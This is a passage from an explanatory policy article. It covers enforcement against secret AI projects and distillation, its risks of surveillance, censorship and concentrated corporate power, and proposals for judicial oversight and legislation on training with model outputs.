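Scher suggests that developers also secure their own valuable data, such as high-quality reinforcement learning environments, which are expensive to make and may never appear in a model's answers. Security would probably keep this data from ordinary competitors, but Scher doubts that companies can withstand hacking by a well-resourced state. Security would therefore only delay others from getting the data, and would be most useful while the data was still better than what they could make themselves.

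### Surveillance, repression and entrenched companies

The tools that work best against secret projects are also easy to abuse. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, searches of their homes, sting operations and lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to carry out political repression, conduct excessive surveillance or suppress legitimate research.

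Restrictions on training data carry a particular risk of censorship. A government that can ban hazardous virology from AI models can use the same inspectors and filters to ban criticism of itself. China's data standard already lists subversion as a category of unwanted content. If people increasingly get their information from AI models, whoever controls the training data will control much of what they read.

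Some tools are much safer than others. A confidential line for whistleblowers affects few innocent people. Software can review code or data and alert an inspector only when it finds a likely violation. Scher suggests having searches approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This would make it harder for local officials to protect a project or for foreign officials to harass a rival. A short public list of restricted subjects would give governments less room to add political ones.

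Enforcement could also protect the largest AI companies from competition. Sokhansanj argues that economic power would become concentrated if these companies could learn from everyone else's work but had broad rights to stop others from learning from their models. Small developers depend more on distillation because they can't afford to build every ability from scratch. Even Michael Kratsios, who signed the White House's April memo against Chinese distillation, called legitimate distillation a vital part of creating open models, according to Sokhansanj.

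Henderson and Lemley would have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful, rather than leaving this to companies' contracts. Such a law could restrict training on outputs that pass on dangerous abilities, but not on outputs such as customer emails. It could also apply when a leading developer uses its own strongest model to train the next one, a practice that the companies' terms of use do not forbid.
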